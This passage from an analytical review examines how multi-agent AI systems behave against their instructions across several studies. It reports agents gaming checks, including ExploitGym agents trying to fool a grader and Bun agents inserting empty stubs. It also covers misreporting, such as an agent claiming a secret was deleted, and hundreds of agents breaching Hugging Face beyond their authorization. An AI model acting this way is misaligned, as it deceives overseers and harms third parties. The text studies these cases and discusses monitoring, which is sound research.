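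When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap fell only to 2.27 points, so refusals explain about 22% of it. Removing them could distort the comparison, since single agents presumably refused the worst requests most often, which would leave them with milder ones. But the gap also appears within individual scenarios. For a request to grow a social media app, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams averaged 3.41.

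The gap might also reflect a bias in the model graders, such as giving higher scores to cautious language. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so careful wording did not raise the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The model graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap.

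This is good evidence that the difference is not an artifact of the graders. It is weaker evidence that individual scores are reliable, because only one crowdworker rated each proposal and human and model scores correlated moderately, at 0.57.

Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies and rules about who could email whom. The gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on any of these. The researchers also found that adding even a few agents told to ignore ethics lowered a team's ethics score without a proportional gain in business performance.

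It's less clear that the gap comes from dividing the work. A team also exchanges emails over many rounds, whereas the single consultant simulates one discussion and writes its report. If repeated revision pushes a proposal toward what the client asked for, a single agent that revised its own draft as often might produce a similar proposal. Comparing teams with such an agent would help separate the two explanations.

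### Whether a newer model closes the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, whose system card, published in November 2025, reports specific tests of its safety as an agent. They then fitted a regression to the scores from both models, which can be written as

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 T N$$

where $T$ is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and $N$ is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between team and single agent is $\beta_1$ for the older model and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ for the newer one. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the change that the newer model brings to a single agent.

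For ethics in the consultancy, $\beta_1 = -0.483$ and $\beta_3 = 0.438$, so the gap shrinks from $-0.483$ (about 2.9 points on the original scale) to $-0.483 + 0.438 = -0.045$. The gap also nearly closes for sepsis, but not for news recommendation.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
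| Sepsis care | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the news task, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 raised ethics scores equally for single agents and teams ($\beta_2 = 0.213$). Teams still scored 0.142 lower than single agents using the same model, but an Opus 4.5 team scored $-0.142 + 0.213 = 0.071$ higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Upgrading the model therefore raised ethics scores more than using a single agent instead of a team would have.

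Shen and colleagues conclude that in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the newer model specifically addressed the problem with teams and did not just make every agent more cautious. But a ceiling on the scores could produce the same pattern. Single Opus 4.1 consultants already averaged 5.75 out of 7 when they complied and 6.86 when they refused, so extra caution could hardly raise their scores, but it could raise the team's scores a lot. In the news task, where single agents had more room to improve, their scores did rise.

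The teams' business advantage also nearly disappeared wherever the ethics gap closed, so a company using Opus 4.5 would have gained little on these measures from a team. Although the gap closed on average, Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores, in scenarios about an auto plant and about election sentiment.

The older Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but Shen and colleagues found no general gap in the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, so a team could not score much lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so its teams were often less effective than its single agents.

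Claude's constitution is also the wrong standard for OpenAI's models, so Shen and colleagues graded them again using OpenAI's Model Spec. Single agents did better than teams in only some scenarios, such as the bank's request (by 1.4 points, p = 0.03) and a company valuation (by 0.3 points, p = 0.01). With this many scenarios, one or two such differences could be due to chance.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that delegating harmful requests to another agent made full compliance more common for some models and less common for others.

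### Constraints left out of sub-tasks

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why Claude's teams behaved differently. Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and anything they didn't write into a part tended to get lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to project revenue or search the web did their part without considering ethics. Single agents saw the whole request and always reasoned about ethics explicitly.

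The software differed in the same way. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50 runs.

One pair of runs shows how far a team's statements can be from its software. The single agent multiplied each article's expected engagement by

$$1 - 0.7 \times \text{misinformation risk}$$

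so an article with a risk of 0.9 kept only 37% of its engagement score. Its system recommended 20% misinformation and collected 2.7 million views. In the team's run, one agent wrote a description that listed minimizing the spread of misinformation as a goal. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which used

$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

With a confidence of 0.9, the code gives an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 a priority of 0.90, and one with a score of 0.1 a priority of 0.34. It therefore put suspected fake news at the top, which resulted in 88% misinformation and 4.1 million views.

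A reader of the team's description would have predicted the opposite of what the software did. Shen and colleagues explain that neither agent could see the other's work. The coder may have built the detection half of the system instead of the recommendation half. The description calls the software a "Misinformation Detection and Content Recommendation System", and a detection system might reasonably put the most suspicious articles first so that someone can review them. The mismatch therefore doesn't mean that the team had settled on views as its real goal.

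The transcripts make this explanation plausible, but they are not a test of it. Researchers could test it by copying the full list of constraints into every sub-task and measuring how much the gap shrinks.

### Objections that do not reach the final decision

Some agents noticed ethical problems, but this often did not change the result. In the consultancy, agents working on narrow tasks ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. The communication director could therefore receive material only from agents who had gone along with the request. In other cases, agents added caveats to a harmful proposal without rejecting it. For example, the bank's proposal had a section on compliance documents because agents had raised ethical concerns.

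The coders had a formal review step, but it didn't work much better. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the ticket. In one news run, a coder devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the coder responsible for ranking to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

Objections can also disappear when agents respond to them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

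Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had already described failures like these in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six experts annotating the runs. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset has over 1,600 annotated runs, and their taxonomy has 14 types of failure. One type is reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent's stated reasoning contradicts what it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and reported a rate of 13.2% for this type.

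Cemri and colleagues studied systems that are now old, so the frequencies they found may no longer hold. The category is still useful, but it wouldn't cover the contradiction in the news software. One agent promised less misinformation, and a different agent, which may never have made that promise, wrote the ranking code, so someone who checked each agent separately could find nothing wrong.

A newer taxonomy, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that each hold private information. One of its categories, "detection without consequence", fits the ignored emails well.

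### Which statement the teams followed

In the consultancy experiment, teams of Opus 4.1 agents did more of what the client asked than single agents did, but departed further from the behavior specification. How well stated goals predict a team's behavior therefore depends on whether those goals come from the client or the specification. A reader could have guessed the team's proposal fairly well from the bank's request alone, but would have guessed the single agent's poorly. The specification alone would have been a better guide to the single agent's proposal than to the team's.

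The software tasks are harder to classify because both aims were in the prompt. The team building the sepsis policy had to minimize missed cases as well as costs. The news task required at least 5 million views with less than 5% misinformation, which allows two fake articles out of 50. The single agent in the example above recommended 10 fake articles, and the team recommended 44. Neither reached 5 million views. The team came closer to that target but exceeded the misinformation limit by much more.

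The ethics scores, like Guo and Wolfe's compliance scores, have no baseline, so they don't show how much reading the specification would improve a forecast.

### Two agents with different goals

Shen and colleagues gave each team a common goal. If agents have different goals, the system may behave in a way that matches none of them. Suppose two agents take turns changing a number. Agent W's goal is 0 and agent U's is 1, and each agent moves the number halfway to its goal on its turn. If the number starts at 0 and U goes first, it becomes 0.5, then 0.25, 0.625, 0.3125 and about 0.656.

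Let $w$ be the number after W's turn and $u$ the number after U's turn, once the pattern has settled. Then

$$w = \frac{u}{2}, \qquad u = \frac{w + 1}{2}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $u = u/4 + 1/2$, so $u = 2/3$ and $w = 1/3$. The number alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and neither agent reaches its goal.

This is a simple case of a model by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*. Each of their agents is a very small version of the type of network used in language models, and it has learned to move a list of numbers one step closer to a target. The two agents update the list in turn:

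$$w_{t+1} = u_t - \eta S_W (u_t - w^*)$$

$$u_{t+1} = w_{t+1} - \eta S_U (w_{t+1} - u^*)$$

Here $w^*$ and $u^*$ are the targets and $\eta$ is the step size. The matrices $S_W$ and $S_U$, which come from the examples in each agent's prompt, determine how strongly that agent pulls in each direction. In the one-number example, $\eta S_W$ and $\eta S_U$ are both 1/2.

If the steps become very small, the alternation disappears and two equally strong agents settle at 1/2. If W pulls three times as strongly as U, they settle at 1/4. In this model, the system's behavior matches neither agent's stated goal, so knowing only one goal would give a poor prediction, but someone who knew both goals and the strength of each pull could calculate the result exactly in advance.

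Agents with different goals don't always reach a compromise. Cosentino and colleagues show that one agent can reach its target exactly if its prompt cancels the other's corrections, and they confirmed this with GPT-5-mini on the same kind of number problem. They also show that an agent that chooses a new target each turn can help its partner reach the partner's goal faster than the partner could alone.

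Real agents' targets are rarely lists of numbers, and the agents can also argue, give in or misunderstand each other. Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego claim in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) that agents with opposed objectives drift into agreement that satisfies neither, but they don't measure this directly. They simulated a website's sales agent trying to get a skeptical visitor, played by another model, to contact a financial advisor. Adding a control program raised the contact rate from 46.1% to 78.1%.

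That result is hard to interpret because the control program limited how much resistance the visitor could report, and a contact counted as a success only if the reported resistance had fallen. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the program changing what the visitor could say.

### When a role displaces the task

Agents' objectives can also conflict when they all come from the same task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of verifiers that reject good answers because their role is to be strict. It doesn't measure how often this happens, but it tests a remedy on a team of five agents with different roles that answers factual questions. A supervising model reads the messages agents send each other and can add advice or send a message back for another attempt.

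Without a supervisor, the team scored 42.5 out of 100 for accuracy, about the same as a single agent's 42.7 on the same benchmarks. With an untrained supervisor, the team's score fell to 41.4 when the supervisor stepped in on about a quarter of the turns. When it stepped in at every handoff, the score fell to 35.3 and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. Like an overly strict verifier, the supervisor seems to have kept intervening when the team would have done better without it.

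The researchers then trained the supervisor with rewards based on the team's final answers. After this training, having the supervisor intervene at every handoff raised the score to 47.8. Most of the gain came from questions that require combining several facts, such as those in the 2Wiki benchmark, where the score rose from 38.8 to 56.9. On two of the three benchmarks with simpler questions, the team did slightly worse than without a supervisor.

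The trained supervisor may have helped by reminding agents of the overall task, but it could also have given them useful search ideas or facts. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to count how often agents put their role ahead of the task, with and without the supervisor.

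## Simulated societies of agents without a shared task

The teams in the experiments above all had a task, so an observer could compare their behavior with what they had been asked to do. In a simulated society, researchers put agents in a shared world, give each one an identity and some rules, and let them act for days without assigning them a shared goal. A forecaster therefore has no collective plan from which to predict that the agents will adopt a tax code or commit widespread arson, and has to rely on the individual prompts, the rules of the world and past experience with the model.

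### From Smallville to longer simulations

Smallville, which Park and colleagues at Stanford University built in 2023, was the first well-known simulation of this kind with language models. Its agents lived in a small town, recorded what they saw, and regularly drew broader conclusions from these records. In its best-known event, the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agents passed on the invitations themselves. Five of the twelve invited agents came. Four of the seven who stayed away told the researchers that they were interested, but they had made no plan to go.

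In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera ran larger populations of agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took on specialized roles and spread cultural norms, including religion. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence World* that Smallville ran for one to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours, and that each used models from a single vendor. Neither study could show whether a different model would have built a different society.

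### Five worlds with the same instructions

Akkil and colleagues, who work at the company that built the simulation, ran five copies of one town for 15 days each. Every copy started with ten agents in the same ten roles, such as risk researcher, conflict mediator and resource strategist. In four copies, all ten agents ran on a single model, a different one in each copy. The fifth copy used a mix of those four models. Across copies, the prompts differed only in a line that told each agent which model it ran on. To limit costs, they used cheaper models rather than each vendor's best.

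An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. The software also lets agents steal credits, punch one another and set buildings on fire, although the rules forbid it. At the town hall, agents vote on proposals to amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. A proposal passes with 70% of the votes, and a separate model carries it out.

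The table shows one run per world, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative of several. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332, with 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily for 15 days | Moderate number, 55–85% in favor | 12 |
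| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose fast until the last death | Few, mostly in favor | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Close to zero | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | Most of any world, close to 55% in favor | 15 |

The written rules did not reliably predict how agents voted. Every prompt included an instruction not to vote for everything, and the constitution required independent judgment. Yet in the Claude world, only about 7 of 332 votes went against a proposal. Some late objections may not have been recorded, because a proposal passes as soon as it has enough support, but a divided population would still have cast more votes against. The constitution also made voting a duty, but the GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

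Agents' offers to one another also predicted little. In the Grok world, agents made roughly 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no bribes.

The official record could also be wrong. In the mixed world, the survivors voted to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, but the agent never appeared.

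### Lies in the world without crime

To look for dishonesty, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions, then checked each suspected deception against the simulation's records. The Claude world, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed lies. In 18 flagged messages, agents asked for a credit and claimed to have none left when the ledger showed they had some. Another 11 flags came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

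These numbers overstate how often agents set out to lie, because a claim sent to five agents counts five times. The 29 flags represent about six episodes. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude world for the first nine days, so an operator who relied on the first week would have had no warning of the lies. The crime figures, however, fit Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that the first week of a run could give early warning of where a society is heading.

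The audit also shows that a model can be an unreliable observer. Outside the Claude world, it confirmed only 21 of the classifier's 52 deception flags. Another 14 were wrong, some because the classifier mistook an agent's true report of a theft or arson for a fabrication. The other 17 concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute.

The summary labels that Akkil and colleagues gave each world need similar caution, and the survivor counts are better evidence. They define collapse as fewer than half of the agents remaining before the end. The mixed, GPT-5-mini and Grok worlds all meet that definition, but they used the label only for the Grok world. They labeled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", which by their definition requires an intact population.

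### The same model among different neighbors

Akkil and colleagues compared the percentage of each model's actions that were violations in its own world and in the mixed one. Grok agents' rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4%, and Gemini agents' from 5.3% to 4.2%. GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. The researchers call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it.

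The drop for Grok is large, but the comparison also changes the agents' roles. In the mixed world, Grok ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The rate in its own world covers all ten roles, including a conflict mediator whose prompt recommended "physical confrontations". Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would remove this problem.

It's also unclear which norms the Grok agents would have picked up. Akkil and colleagues describe the agents around Grok as a low-violation majority when they explain its improvement, but they describe a high-violation majority when they discuss the good conduct of the two Claude agents in the same world. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes, so most of the agents did behave well. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, which shows that a model's average can hide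 large differences between its agents.

Claude's increase comes from one episode involving one agent, Kade. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the count includes the threat even though it isn't a crime under the study's own definition. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so Kade may have had the same disposition in both worlds but a reason to retaliate only in the mixed one. Either way, someone forecasting Kade's behavior would have needed to know about Flora.

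### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, keeps the model fixed and varies the conditions instead. Twenty agents, all running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, search for food on a grid. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, but it can reproduce and leave behind artifacts, which are text notes that others can read, edit or destroy. A run ends after 3,000 steps or when the last agent dies. The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times, and the table gives averages for six of the conditions.

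| Condition | What differs from the standard condition | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No motivation | Prompt contains only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | Prompt encourages innovation | 108 | 9.6 |
| Inert artifacts | Agents can write notes but not perceive them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
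| Abundance | Plentiful food and the longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |

In the creative condition, the prompt predicted individual behavior fairly well. Agents were instructed to balance creativity with survival. They followed the part about creativity, writing far more notes than in any other condition in the table, but neglected to find food and reproduce. The population died out after barely more than one lifetime, an outcome not specified in any prompt.

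The condition with inert artifacts tests whether a shared written record keeps a society cohesive. Without this record, groups showed less collective memory and division of labor, and agents were less altruistic. This suggests the notes mattered, but the change also shortened the agents' prompts and removed some of their possible actions. Showing agents notes of similar length from an unrelated run would be a better control. The notes evidently weren't necessary for survival, since populations lasted longest without them.

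Cultural norms were also most common where agents couldn't read any notes. The paper explains that agents can pass on norms by talking, but such norms probably don't last. That may be true, but the number of norms per group doesn't measure how long each lasted.

Artifacts don't always do what their text describes. One agent created an "Energy Sharing Hub" and wrote that activating it would transfer 10 units of energy, but artifacts in this world are only text, so it could not transfer any. In another note, an agent ordered all agents to report to a particular square and threatened those who refused. Later notes called for independence. These texts show that agents wrote about authority, but to find out whether any agent had it, researchers would have to count how many agents went to the square.

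The survival times and artifact counts come directly from the simulator, but the findings on altruism, norms and division of labor depend on Claude models that read and tagged the logs. A second pass to correct tagging errors was also done by a model. Many flags failed the audit in Emergence World, so small differences between conditions on the tagged measures are weak evidence.

### Agents that waited for instructions

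Simulated agents are busy partly because the software makes them act. The Emergence World prompt tells agents to favor action over talk and warns that they lose energy if they are passive. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents that had more freedom but showed much less initiative. The six agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. They had their own servers, email accounts and lasting memory, and could rewrite their operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

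The agents could schedule work for themselves and pursue a goal over several days, but they rarely did. Even an agent told to act autonomously usually asked its owner for detailed instructions. The scheduling software was faulty at first, which may explain some of this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no increase in initiative after fixing it. Humans started most of the agents' actions, so this society did not run on its own as the other two did.

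Several agents reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise. A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its email program and claimed that the secret was gone. Ash had lost access to its own mail, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The next day, Ash posted a public account of the incident as proof that it could refuse harmful requests.

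An agent's refusal could be just as misleading. Jarvis, which managed an invented person's mailbox, refused to give a stranger a social security number that appeared in one of the emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number. Shapira and colleagues were looking for individual failures, so these cases show that such failures happen but not how often.

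### Emergent or prompted

Researchers often call the patterns in these societies emergent. Mintzberg uses the word for patterns that nobody intended. In a simulated society, it should also mean that the pattern arose from interaction between the agents, because an unintended pattern could instead come from the model's training, an agent's prompt or the rules of the environment.

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) usefully count a result as emergent only if it persists when incidental details of the implementation change. They also argue that the norms language models form and the different roles they take on depend on what the models learned in pretraining.

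In TerraLingua, one agent announced at step 0, before any interaction, that it was there "to explore and cooperate". Both goals are on the list of possible goals in the standard prompt. The paper attributes the agents' cooperative tendency partly to training.

Much of the seemingly spontaneous politics in Emergence World was already in the agents' role prompts. On the first day in the Claude world, Flora, the resource strategist, proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the others passed it. Flora had been prompted to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive. The prompts also encouraged some of the violence. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways for agents to regain influence, one of their basic needs, though they also described physical violence as a crime.

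The table lists changes that would help to separate the explanations. None of them requires a new simulator.

| Pattern | Possible source | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly greetings and cooperation in TerraLingua | Training, or the list of goals in the prompt | Run other model families, and compare with the condition without the list |
| Tax on inactive agents | Flora's role | Give the role to another agent, or remove all roles |
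| Violence in the Grok and Gemini worlds | The influence that agents gain from punching | Remove this reward but keep the tool |
| A monument that the agent Lovely built to dead agents in the mixed world | Lovely's role as the city's memory | Run the same model in that world with a neutral role |

A more general control would remove interaction between the agents by replacing the messages each one receives with messages from a different run. If the agents still passed taxes or built monuments, interaction within that population wouldn't be necessary to explain the behavior. None of these controls would show whether a society acts as a single agent, which requires separate formal tests.

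### What different outcomes say about the instructions

Emergence World shows a limit on what the instructions can predict, even if every pattern in it came from training, the prompts or the environment. The four single-model worlds had the same roles, rules and starting resources, so a forecast based on these alone would be the same for all four. But all ten agents survived in two of the worlds, and none survived in the other two.

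This argument is good as far as it goes, but one run per model can't show why the worlds diverged. Suppose that every population had a 50% chance of surviving, whatever model it ran on. Exactly two of four would then survive with probability

$$\binom{4}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \frac{6}{16} = 37.5\%$$

so the published result would be unremarkable. Now suppose that researchers ran each model five times and all five runs of each model ended the same way. If survival were a coin toss, the chance of this would be $(1/16)^4$, or about 1 in 65,000.

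Knowing which model the agents use can make a forecaster much more accurate if the model determines the outcome, but it won't help if chance does. In that case, the outcomes may have diverged only because the simulation is so fragile that one early theft can lead to disaster. Choosing one run to represent several could also make the models look more different than they are.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say that the broad outcome for each world stayed the same. If so, the defense is probably sound. Publishing the number of survivors in every run would let others check it.

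Instructions can still help predict behavior despite this divergence. In TerraLingua, replacing a few sentences of the prompt while keeping the same model cut the average survival time from 1,671 steps to 108. Someone who had already observed that model under both prompts could use the wording to forecast the next run, but could have predicted much less from the wording alone.

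## Records of agent systems acting on real software and networks

In 2026, two groups of agents, each much larger than any group in the experiments above, acted on real software. One group, run by OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that each agent was supposed to take alone. The other group followed a written plan to translate a widely used program into a different programming language.

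### The assignment and the message board

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. Each agent got a program with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve a secret text called a flag. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work without contact with one another. The assignment did not authorize them to touch another company's systems.

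The main outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed the messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

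Many of the tasks had no valid solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service that supplied software packages to all the agents. On July 8, one agent left a request for help there. Others replied, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

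The message board turned separate test-takers into a composite AI system that nobody had designed. One agent with a large budget began acting as an orchestrator, and during its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed conventions such as "hold" and "veto" for shared resources, but some agents ignored them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and gives an example of agents blocking one another's work.

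On July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. About 700 agents joined in total.

### What the agents were after

By then, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August technical report also says they were looking for solutions.

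Many agents seem to have been interested in both the grader and solutions or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues had a model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 with an interest in the grader and 89 with an interest in solutions or records. It labeled the grader as the primary motive for around 60% of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

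OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack did not improve any agent's score.

### Which records could have predicted the attack

Someone who had read only the prompt would have expected each agent to attack its assigned program and nothing else. Knowing which task an agent had would have helped. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

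$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as any other task. This would have told a forecaster which agents were likely to look for a way around their task, but not that they would end up inside another company's servers.

The prompt can still make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In this evaluation, the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the figure doesn't isolate the prompt's effect.

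A forecaster who knew the real scoring rule would have wrongly expected the agents to submit their flags and stop. The rule the agents thought applied predicts their behavior much better, including their continuing to work for days after they had the flags. It doesn't fully explain why some of them ran experiments that could ruin their own run to gather information for others. In several of these cases, the agent thought it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so the experiment put little at risk.

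The agents' written reasoning predicted their next actions well. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI also used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation, and it gives no false-alarm rate, so the claim is weak evidence of how well monitoring would have worked in advance.

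The ethical doubts that agents expressed in their reasoning were a much weaker guide to their behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents described the attack as outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. OpenAI describes an agent that reasoned it should not do unauthorized harm, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part. Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as social engineering.

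The messages on the board showed where the group as a whole was heading. On July 9, nearly two days before the first successful intrusion, an agent asked there for a Hugging Face login. But most of the activity then concerned other ways to fool the grader, and an observer could easily have expected one of those to grow instead. The messages pointed clearly to Hugging Face by the morning of July 11, only hours before the agents spread through its systems.

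The behavior of earlier agents was probably the best predictor of what later agents would do. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had left notes for one another in the same package service in May, and some had used Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on July 7, and a new message board appeared the next day.

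Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such episodes as warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on. A forecaster who knew this history would have had good reason to expect another message board and some reason to expect misuse of Hugging Face logins. An attack by 700 agents would have been much harder to foresee.

### A port that mostly followed its plan

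Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 50 automated workflows rewrote Bun in 11 days in May, with up to 64 Claude agents running at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had acquired Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

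The plan was to translate 535,496 lines of code as literally as possible and keep Bun's behavior the same. Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents compiled a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. The work then went through several stages:

1. Translate all 1,448 files.
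2. Fix the compiler errors.
3. Get Bun's commands to run.
4. Pass Bun's existing tests.
5. Clean up the code.

For most of this work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and Sumner told them to find faults. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, by contrast, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work.

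Sumner tried the procedure on three files before starting on the rest. The stages then happened broadly in the planned order, as expected, because he started a separate workflow for each kind of work. This arrangement resembles the enforced plans that Oota and colleagues tested.

Most of the problems arose within stages. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to disrupt each other's unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude update the workflow's instructions to ban the commands that caused this, then split the agents among four copies. When he asked the agents to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

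With both the empty stand-ins and the attempts to fool ExploitGym's grader, agents looked for a way to pass a check without doing the work being checked. The stand-ins did far less damage. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the workflows, and the later tests would probably have exposed many of the stand-ins anyway.

Some of Bun's tests use so much memory or start so many processes that they can disrupt everything else on the machine. Sumner writes that they needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide, so he had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

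### What the tests and the plan could predict

Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could use the same tests before and after the port. There were more than 60,000 of them on one Linux system. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code on May 14, after all the tests had passed on every platform and he had checked that they were really running. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

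Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version resolves. One regression came from a temporary value in the translated code, marked with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper one. The comment was in effect a stated plan with one step, but the system never carried it out. As a result, the number of long filenames that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

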